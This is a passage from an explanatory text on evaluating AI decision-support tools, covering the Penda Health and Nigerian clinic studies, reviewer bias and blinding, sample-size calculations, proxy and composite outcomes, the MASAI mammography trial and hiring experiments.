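The more serious concern is that officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. The tool prompted them to fill gaps, and the physicians could judge only what was written. Suppose the true error rate is 20% in both groups and the physicians catch 70% of the errors. Without the tool, they also wrongly flag 10% of the sound decisions because the notes are too thin to show the reasons for them. With fuller notes, they wrongly flag only 5%. The reported error rate is then 18% with the tool and 22% without it, a relative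 reduction of 18%, even though the true error rate is the same.

The size of the bias at Penda is unknown, and fuller notes could also have exposed errors that thin ones hid. History-taking errors, which depend most directly on what the officer wrote down, fell the most. Some of this drop is real, since an officer who must fill in a missing history may have to ask the patient about it. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0, so officers may have been more careful.

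The researchers also had two of OpenAI's models rate all of the notes. These ratings showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did, such as 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13%. Each model agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with one another. But the officers with the tool had already revised their notes in response to a model from the same company. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may have tailored the notes to such models, an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work toward it.

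According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company paid for the study, advised on developing the tool and analyzed the results with Penda. It also chose the physicians, and seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Blinding kept these interests out of the individual ratings, but they could still have influenced the choice of scale, period and statistical model, so a plan published before the study would have been valuable.

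The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it (p = 0.23), and Penda reached only about 40% of patients. Their answers were also a poor measure of quality, because patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when reviewers thought they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%). A later randomized trial at Penda, published in 2026, had a similar result. An expert panel rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, but there was no significant difference in treatment failures.

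The study is good evidence that Penda's program changed what officers did and wrote, and moderate evidence that it improved their decisions. A reviewer who sees only the note can't distinguish these two effects any further.

### Two plans for the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by using reviewers who had met the patients. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers, who have less training than physicians but are often the main providers in rural areas.

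A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A large language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised one. An on-site physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither of the worker's plans affected the patient's care. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the two plans, labeled A and B in random order. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered one.

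Comparing two plans for the same patient removes differences between patients from the comparison. When the researchers used only the plan that each physician rated first, and so compared different patients, the margin of error for the share of plans with an error was almost three times as wide. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would have taken about eight times as many patients.

A weakness of pairing is that the unassisted plan is only a draft. Workers who know they will get feedback may put less effort into it, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit. They may also learn from earlier feedback and write better drafts, which would make the benefit look smaller. The researchers therefore planned to check whether the two plans became more alike over time.

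The workers reacted very favorably to the tool. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of encounters, they said the feedback had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of encounters, although more than half agreed in a final survey that it sometimes made errors. Having to write an explanation for each error probably discouraged them from reporting more.

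The on-site physicians saw little improvement:

| Physicians' rating of the plan | Unassisted | Change with the model's feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains any error | 64.2% | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Missing a medication | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| Incorrect or unnecessary medication | 20.8% | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Missing care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

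The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from about 4 points fewer errors to about 2 points more. If reviewer error meant that the physicians' ratings captured only half of any real difference, the data would still be consistent with a true fall of about 8 points. That would be worthwhile, but small for a tool that changed most of the prescriptions when nearly two-thirds of the plans had something wrong with them.

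The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, were mixed. After the feedback, workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, only one of which would have been positive. This was mostly an improvement, because few patients had malaria in the dry season. Workers also ordered 27 more anemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and each set found one additional case. About 11% of the adults whom the researchers screened had anemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. These results give no sign that the model chose well, though the counts are too small to show that it chose badly. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for any of the three conditions barely changed.

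The researchers also used GPT-5 to compare the feedback with the physicians' plans. The feedback contained 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plans closer, so workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the good advice.

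### Why the academic reviewers disagreed

The researchers also sent the records of 59 patients to academic physicians from a local university and teaching hospital. Two of them reviewed each patient without having met them. They saw the on-site physician's notes and the test results, then rated the worker's two plans blind. They preferred the assisted plans much more strongly than the on-site physicians did:

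| Effect of the model's feedback, same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contains any error (points) | −15.8 | −3.6 (not significant) |
| Risk of short-term harm (points) | −12.5 | −5.0 (not significant) |
| Risk of long-term harm (points) | −8.4 | −6.5 (not significant) |
| Rated less harmful than the other plan (points) | +25.4 | −7.1 (not significant) |

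The researchers chose these atypical patients because the on-site physician had judged the unassisted plan very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. Selecting unusually bad ratings of the unassisted plan should make the assisted plan look better by comparison, through regression to the mean, yet the physicians' ratings showed no clear benefit.

Chance might account for part of the disagreement. The gap between −15.8 and −3.6 has a standard error of roughly 6.5 points, so it falls just short of conventional significance. The gap in the last row is harder to attribute to chance. The two sets of reviewers also agreed hardly better than chance on individual plans, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.06 for short-term harm.

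The academics could have mistaken better notes for better care. The model pointed out gaps and inconsistencies in the worker's note, so a revised plan would tend to fit the written facts better. Someone with only the file would notice that improvement but, unlike someone who had examined the patient, might not be able to tell whether the plan suited that person. The academics also had the physician's notes, so they didn't rely entirely on the worker's account, but those notes are a summary too.

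The researchers' reading of the cases suggests that high blood pressure contributed to the disagreement. The model often prompted workers to address it, and the academics gave this more credit than the on-site physicians did. The academics had four years of postgraduate training, so they may have judged the long-term risk better. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the drugs or thought the complaint that brought them in mattered more.

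Some evidence suggests that the on-site physicians didn't simply overlook long-term risk. They saw a risk of long-term harm in 47% of these patients' unassisted plans, while the academics saw one in 20%, though the way the researchers selected the patients inflates the first figure. The two groups also gave similar estimates of how much the feedback reduced that risk. The clinics instructed the model to address high blood pressure only when there were signs of a severe heart condition, because it was a low priority. Yet the published sample response begins with advice to the worker to recheck a reading of 163/107. The on-site physicians may therefore have been applying the clinics' priorities, which the academics didn't share.

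The laboratory tests can't resolve this because none of them concerned blood pressure. For the acute illnesses that bring most people to these clinics, the test results favor the on-site physicians' view. It is still unknown whether the patients with high blood pressure would have been better off with the assisted plans. Finding out would require treating some of them according to those plans and following them for years.

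### Order effects and guessing

The Nigerian study also shows how easily a small fault in a blind review can produce a misleading result. Being read first lowered a plan's chance of being judged the less harmful of the two by 7.2 points, while the model's feedback raised that chance by only 2.8 points. For the first few weeks, a software fault always showed physicians the unassisted plan first. Had this continued, the assisted plans would have appeared about 10 points better, mostly because of reading order. The researchers discovered the fault during the study and excluded the affected visits from the physicians' ratings, which left 491 of 660 visits.

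Hiding the labels did not fully blind the physicians. When asked which plan the model had influenced, those who guessed were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also rated the plan they believed was AI-assisted more favorably. If reviewers like or distrust AI, correct guesses let that attitude bias the results.

Adjusting for the guesses left the estimated effects on errors and harm close to zero. This adjustment is imperfect because a physician may guess that a plan is assisted because it is better, in which case the adjustment removes some of the real benefit. A cleaner check is to have reviewers score the first plan before they see the second, so that they have nothing to compare it with. The researchers had planned this check, and the first-plan ratings also showed no significant fall in errors, though these estimates were much less precise.

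At no extra cost, an organization can ask its reviewers to guess which decisions involved the AI tool. If they are right far more often than chance, the organization should find the clue, such as a stock phrase, and remove it before the main review.

### Separating the decision from the write-up

The documentation problem also occurs outside medicine. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams that saw the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes. A reviewer reading those notes might have rated the teams' decisions as more careful even if they were not.

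The best protection is a source of facts that the tool can't influence. In Nigeria it was a second examination of each patient, which is expensive but feasible for a few hundred cases. A court could give reviewers a recording of the hearing, and a company could have someone outside the hiring team interview a sample of the applicants again. If none of this is possible, reviewers can rate each decision using only a standard list of facts, collected in the same way for both groups. They then won't see the decision-maker's reasons, some of which may be good.

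An organization can also test its reviewers by planting records. Staff choose some decisions known to be sound and some known to be wrong, write a brief and a full version of each, and mix them into the pile so that no reviewer sees both versions of the same decision. If reviewers flag the brief versions more often, the difference measures how much the writing alone sways them. The evaluator can also use the planted records to estimate the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity for each style, and then correct the reported error rates.

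Planted records are especially useful if the reviewer is an AI model, which makes it affordable to review every decision instead of a sample. AI reviewers don't always favor AI-assisted work. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the Nigerian plans, neither GPT-5 nor the on-site physicians found a significant reduction in harm. But GPT-5 flagged a risk of short-term harm in 96% of the unassisted plans, compared with 52% for the physicians, and a reviewer that flags nearly everything can't detect much improvement. A newer model may be a far better judge, but this has to be tested on decisions whose quality is already known.

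## Rare and slow outcomes

Outcomes are the natural final test of a tool, because better notes can sway a reviewer but can't change whether a patient recovers or dies. However, the outcomes people care about most are usually rare, slow or both. An organization needs surprisingly many cases before outcome counts can distinguish a useful tool from a useless one.

### Counting the cases needed

*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose 2.0% of a clinic's patients have a bad outcome, and a tool would cut this to 1.6%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the clinic would expect about 20 bad outcomes without the tool and 16 with it. But the gap between two such counts typically varies by about six by chance. In more than a fifth of trials this size, the group with the tool would have more bad outcomes than the other group, even though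 the tool works.

The usual target is 80% power at the 5% significance level. The number of cases needed in each group is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The part in square brackets measures how much chance moves the results. The 7.85 is roughly the square of 2.8. A difference becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for four trials in five to reach significance. For the clinic, n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004², or about 17,300 patients per group.

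Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, an effect half as large needs about four times as many cases. The table shows what happens when the tool always prevents a fifth of bad outcomes but their starting rate varies:

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Cases needed per group | Bad outcomes expected without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,400 | 290 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 | 350 |
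| 0.2% | 0.16% | 176,000 | 350 |

The last column hardly changes, so when outcomes are rare, detecting a 20% reduction takes about 350 bad outcomes in the comparison group, however many cases that requires. Detecting a 50% reduction takes about 50, and a 10% reduction takes about 1,500.

These figures assume unrelated cases. If a lottery assigns the tool to clinicians, the sample has to grow by the clustering factor given earlier, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the *design effect*. With 94 patients per clinician, even an intracluster correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93. The clinic's trial would then need about 33,400 patients per group instead of 17,300, which would take about 355 clinicians in each group.

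### The randomized trial at Penda Health

The 2025 study of Penda Health's AI Consult relied on physicians' ratings of notes. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics to measure patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, who were treated by 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death.

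| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool (unadjusted odds ratio 1.08), but the trial's main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of rates, so the adjusted estimate is about 23% fewer failures with the tool.

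The two figures can point in opposite directions because the lottery assigned officers, and each clinic had only about six of them. The split within a clinic could therefore be very lopsided. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If patients at Zimmerman were sicker than patients at Pipeline, the group with the tool would do worse overall even if the tool helped at both clinics. This table uses the real numbers of patients at two of the clinics with invented numbers of failures:

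| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 20 of 401 (5.0%) | 44 of 1,088 (4.0%) |
| Pipeline | 12 of 585 (2.1%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 986 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,178 (3.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by a percentage point at each clinic, but the combined rate rises by 0.6 points, an example of Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis mostly avoids this by comparing officers with colleagues at the same clinic. It also keeps one busy officer with difficult patients from skewing the result.

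The adjusted figure is more credible because the tool can't have affected which clinic a patient went to. But it depends on a statistical model, so readers can't check it by counting. Randomizing separately within each clinic, as Penda did for its 2025 study, would probably have brought the two figures closer together.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest and that large effects are unlikely, but their interval doesn't quite support this. It runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Only about 20 per 1,000 failed, so 13 fewer would be a very large improvement. The trial is stronger evidence against a large increase in failures than against a large reduction.

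The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Assuming a design effect of 1.5, they set a target of 9,000 patients. Few tools could halve treatment failures, most of which may have little to do with the officer's decisions. If the true effect was a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, and the design effect was 1.93, a trial this size had only about an 18% chance of detecting it. A significant result would also have exaggerated the effect, because the observed difference had to be about 0.75 percentage points to reach significance, nearly twice the true difference.

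Running the trial for longer would not have fixed this; the trial needed more officers. With a correlation of 0.01, 51 officers can never provide more information than 5,100 unrelated patients. With the lower correlation implied by the researchers' own assumption (about 0.006), the limit is roughly 9,000, still well short of 17,300.

Rare outcomes also make a study sensitive to missing data. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other group. Those 90 people were under 1% of all patients, but they equal nearly half the number of treatment failures (196). There is no indication that the missing patients did badly, but if many of them had, the adjusted estimate would have changed.

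### Better notes, similar patients

The trial's physicians also rated a sample of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for each of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. The title of the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, refers to this result. But as in the 2025 study, the ratings may partly reflect fuller notes.

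Officers' prescriptions and diagnoses did not show an improvement as large as the ratings suggest. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% for officers without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw, compared with 5.5% for officers without the tool. Some of these comparisons involve only a few hundred patients, so they don't contradict the ratings. The clearest change was a drop in antibiotic spending of about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

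The officers also followed the tool's advice only in part. Physicians reviewed 1,000 visits with a red alert and considered the advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of them, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. The physicians thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Even perfect advice has limited potential to help patients if officers follow it this inconsistently.

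Better decisions might also have made little difference within 14 days. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the press release that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment. But in a patient with high blood pressure, the benefit of a correct diagnosis would take years to appear. So the officers' decisions may have improved without changing many outcomes, or may have improved less than their notes did, and the trial can't show which.

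The researchers considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospitalizations, which don't depend on anyone's judgment. Two outside academics estimated that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided against it. This estimate seems, if anything, low, because by the formula, detecting a 20% fall from the comparison group's 0.37% rate would take about 95,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering. At the original trial's pace, enrolling 100,000 patients would have taken more than two years, and by then few people would have been interested in how GPT-4o performed.

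### Composite outcomes

Treatment failure at Penda was a *composite outcome*, which counts a case if any of several bad things happens. This gave the researchers 196 events to compare instead of 31 deaths and hospitalizations. The harm index in the Colorado trial, which drew on linked hospital records, served the same purpose.

Adding an outcome to a composite measure helps only if the tool affects that outcome. Suppose a tool cuts a bad outcome from 1.0% to 0.8%. Detecting that change takes about 35,000 cases per group. If the evaluator adds an equally common outcome that the tool can't change, the composite falls from 2.0% to 1.8%, and detecting that takes about 73,000 cases per group, roughly twice as many.

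A composite can also hide a trade-off, because it usually counts a return visit and a death as one event each. If a tool cuts return visits from 80 to 60 while hospitalizations rise from 12 to 15 and deaths from 2 to 4, the total falls from 94 to 79, and the evaluator can truthfully report 16% fewer failures. The two extra deaths could easily be chance, but anyone deciding whether to keep the tool should see them, so evaluators should publish every component separately.

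Studying people at higher risk is another way to get more events from fewer cases. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI software examined the mammograms of women whose results had been negative and picked out those at high risk of breast cancer. The researchers compared women who then had an MRI scan with women who did not. Their composite, "early detection failure," included three things:

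- an *interval cancer*, meaning one that doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening
- an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimeters
- a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes

Over 27 months, the rate of the composite outcome was 4.8 per 1,000 with MRI and 26.1 without it, or roughly 3 women versus 18 among the 1,315 in the trial. Detecting a difference this large takes only about 520 women per group. Nearly all of the difference came from interval cancers, which were 19.4 per 1,000 lower with MRI, so combining the outcomes obscured little in this case. But because the software had selected every woman in the trial, the comparison shows the effect of MRI on those women, not whether the software selected better than a doctor or a simpler rule would have.

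### Proxy outcomes

A *proxy outcome* is an earlier or more frequent measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. Using one can greatly reduce the sample a study needs. In the earlier stroke example, getting a preventive drug to another 5.8% of patients lowered the stroke rate of the whole group by only about 0.12 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about a million patients per group, while detecting a rise in prescriptions from 50% to 55.8% would take about 1,200.

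Prescribing is a good proxy when, as in this example, other trials have already established the drug's effect. An evaluator then only needs to show that the tool gets the drug to more of the right patients. The remaining risk is that these extra patients differ from those in the trials, for instance by being less likely to keep taking the drug.

A proxy is much weaker evidence when nobody has established its link to the outcome. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews trials of software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. A trial needs fewer than 200 patients per group to detect a difference that large. But the gain was concentrated in small adenomas, most of which would never become cancer,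 and neither of the trials Sánchez describes in detail measured cancer or deaths. The software could find adenomas in a third more patients but prevent a much smaller share of cancers.

Past correlation between a proxy and an outcome doesn't guarantee that changing the proxy will change the outcome. Suppose patients at a clinic recover faster if they see clinical officers who write fuller notes. Careful officers may both write fuller notes and make better decisions. If so, a tool that lengthens everyone's notes would raise the proxy, note length, without making anyone more careful.

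Finding more disease can mislead in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports a non-AI study in which MRI screening found more early-stage cancers than mammography among high-risk women, but the rate of advanced cancers did not fall. Earlier detection may not have prevented advanced cancers, or the study may have been too small or too short to show that it did.

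### Five years for an answer about mammograms

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows what waiting for a better measure involves. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomized 105,934 women in Sweden's screening program. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

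The results came out in the order in which the data could supply them:

| Published | Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first 80,033 women | Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |
| 2023, first 80,033 women | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 (p = 0.052) |
| Later, all women | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 (p = 0.002) |
| January 2026, all women | Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 (p = 0.41) |

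The workload results came first because every mammogram adds to the evidence. The results on cancers found at screening took longer because screening finds cancer in only about one woman in 200. Interval cancers are rarer still, and the researchers had to follow every woman for two years to count them.

Interval cancers matter because cancers found at screening are only a proxy. Software that finds more cancers may be catching dangerous ones in time, or finding some that would never have caused harm (*overdiagnosis*). Based on the published figures, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other.

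Since random assignment made the two groups alike, about the same number of women in each should have been developing cancer. Unless the 65 extra diagnoses arose by chance, they are cancers that would have surfaced after the two years were up, or never. A second round of screening could distinguish these possibilities, but the trial covered only one. If the AI had only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should later find fewer cancers in the AI group.

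In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, since invasive cancers are more likely to cause harm than those that have not spread into surrounding tissue, but it isn't conclusive, because a small invasive cancer can grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

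The same uncertainty affects the trial's most favorable figure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) with AI. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, including any that didn't need finding.

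### Non-inferior does not mean fewer

The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between groups with this many cases. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the comparison group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase.

The researchers had designed a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. Before the results, they set a margin of 20%. AI-supported reading would pass if the confidence interval excluded a rate of interval cancers more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The upper limit was 18%, so it passed. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1. Some hypothetical results show how separate the two verdicts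 are:

| Confidence interval for the ratio | Non-inferior, with a 20% margin? | Shown to be different? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | Yes | No |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Yes | Yes, fewer |
| 0.65 to 1.25 | No | No |
| 1.02 to 1.15 | Yes | Yes, more |

In the last row, the new method is certainly non-inferior and almost certainly worse.

Many reports of the trial presented its noninferiority result as a reduction in interval cancers. AusDoc's headline announced a 12% cut, Lund University's read "Fewer missed cancer cases," and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases." HealthDay's headline, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), was accurate. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reported that Jessie Gommers,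 the paper's lead author, acknowledged that the study "was not powered to show superiority." The data are weak evidence for either a reduction or an increase in interval cancers, though a small reduction is a better guess than a small increase.

Gommers and colleagues also report fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds in the AI group: 75 invasive cancers against 89, 38 large ones against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. These categories overlap, so they aren't three separate confirmations. Chance could plausibly explain even the widest gap, the one in aggressive subtypes.

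The choice of margin is a value judgment, like the relative weight given to false positives and false negatives. A 20% margin allows up to about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 19 in a group the size of MASAI's. Accepting that risk in exchange for 44% less reading makes more sense where radiologists are scarce. MASAI's results would have failed the test with a 15% margin, so researchers need to set the margin before they see any results.

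Sloppiness also makes non-inferiority easier to show, though it usually makes a benefit harder to show. Suppose a tool raises errors by 30% when people use it, but they use it in only a third of cases. The overall error rate rises by 10%, so a large enough trial will show that the tool is non-inferior with a 20% margin. This was less of a concern in MASAI, because the software's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, whether or not they paid attention to its marks.

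By the formula, detecting a 12% reduction, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, would require about 590,000 women per group, compared with about 53,000 in MASAI. The largest trial planned so far is EDITH in England, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). EDITH randomly assigns whole clinic days, according to its ISRCTN registration. The University of Warwick describes three groups and lists the main outcomes as cancers found and women recalled for more tests.

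If the three groups are equal in size, each will have about 220,000 women. At the Swedish rates, that would give about a 40% chance of detecting a 12% fall in interval cancers, before allowing for clustering. England screens women less often than Sweden, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear and should raise that chance somewhat. The researchers will follow the women for four more years to count later cancers, but the trial's main result will still be based on proxy measures.

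### When outcome data will not answer the question

An organization can often tell in advance that it will have too few bad outcomes to show whether a tool helped. It can compare the number it expects each year in cases decided without the tool with the 350 needed to detect a 20% reduction. A hospital unit with 50 deaths a year that withholds the tool from half of its patients would expect 25 deaths a year in the comparison group. It would need 14 years, and longer if the patients are clustered.

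Few tools stay the same for that long. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of one company's software, and its main result appeared nearly five years after the first woman took part. Agweyu and colleagues say their results should be read as a benchmark for a particular time, since newer models are likely to perform better. When a tool changes before its outcomes are known, the outcome data can at best describe an earlier version.

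A larger sample won't help if the decision has little effect on the outcome, as may have been the case with bail decisions in Dane County.

Outcome counts can still reveal large harms. Detecting a doubling of a 2% failure rate takes about 1,100 cases per group, which a medium-sized organization can collect within months. Rare harms are harder to rule out. If none of n cases has a certain kind of harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. At Penda, an independent review attributed no serious adverse event to the tool among 4,693 patients. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560 patients, or some 640 events a year in a health system with a million visits a year.

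An organization with too few bad outcomes to compare will usually learn more about whether its decisions improved by judging the decisions themselves. The blind re-review in the earlier example needed only about 2,800 decisions per group, even with imperfect reviewers.

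## Hiring, business advice and one-off decisions

Courts and clinics handle thousands of similar cases, which makes large comparison groups possible. Some companies also hire at a scale that allows this. A call-center operator, for example, may take on hundreds of people a month and learn within a year which of them stayed. For small-business owners, the results of a choice are hard to separate from ordinary swings in trade. A board that buys another company, or a ministry that picks a policy, may face only a few such decisions a year. The methods used in courts and clinics therefore work well for hiring, less well for running a shop, and barely for an acquisition, where an evaluator has to measure something other than the result.

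### Job tests and the recruiters who overrode them

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that employ people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call handling. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. The firms began giving recruiters the results of an online test at different dates in different offices. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they liked.

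When the researchers compared workers hired in the same month and allowed for lasting differences between offices, people hired with the test stayed about 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to last a year. In the raw figures, the test appears to have done harm, because workers hired before it had stayed longer. But those workers had joined about 16 months earlier on average and so had more time to build up a long stay, and a fifth of all workers were still employed when the data ended. The same bias can affect any evaluation of a slow outcome.

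This is the simple staggered-rollout regression that can give misleading estimates when a tool's effect changes over time. The effect here seems to have grown, so the regression may have understated the benefit. But firms that buy a test probably expect to gain from it, so other firms might gain less.

To study overrides, the researchers counted one exception for each pair of applicants for the same job in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one. Suppose 10 greens and 5 yellows apply for three openings, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. Eight greens went unhired, so hiring the yellow counts as 8 exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum of 30 exceptions, so the exception rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

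Recruiters who overrode the test more often made worse hires. People hired by recruiters with a one standard deviation higher override rate stayed in the job for about 6% less time, even compared with those hired by colleagues at the same office choosing from similar applicants. Their output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of hires, was no higher. This suggests that recruiters sometimes overrode the test without knowing anything it had missed.

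Hiring has its own version of selective labels, because nobody sees how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and the office hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant hired first. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer, which could be chance. The firms kept no record of job offers, so some apparent overrides were probably cases where green applicants had turned the job down. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

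In the journal version, *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) also conclude that recruiters often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken. This matches the bail study, in which most judges did worse than the score. But no firm randomly took away its recruiters' discretion, so the hiring study can't show what a ban on overrides would do. The researchers warn that a ban could demoralize recruiters and block the few who do know better.

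### Randomizing who conducts the interview

Random assignment gives a firmer answer. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment at a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a phone interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire after reviewing the interview and a standardized test, so the AI changed the information they used to decide.

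These are the results for the 53,660 applications that had no choice of interviewer:

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | +10 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +10 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 | +8 |
| Received an offer but not employed after one month | 41 | 43 | +2 |

More offers alone would prove little, since recruiters might have lowered their standards. With AI interviews, the company hired 8 more people per 1,000 who lasted a month (call them stayers), which, by the method from the Dane County bail trial, means it also missed 8 fewer. It made about 2 more offers per 1,000 to people who didn't last. The AI interviews are better for the company unless a wasted offer is roughly three times as bad as a missed stayer. Allowing for chance, the gain in stayers was between about 4 and 12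 per 1,000.

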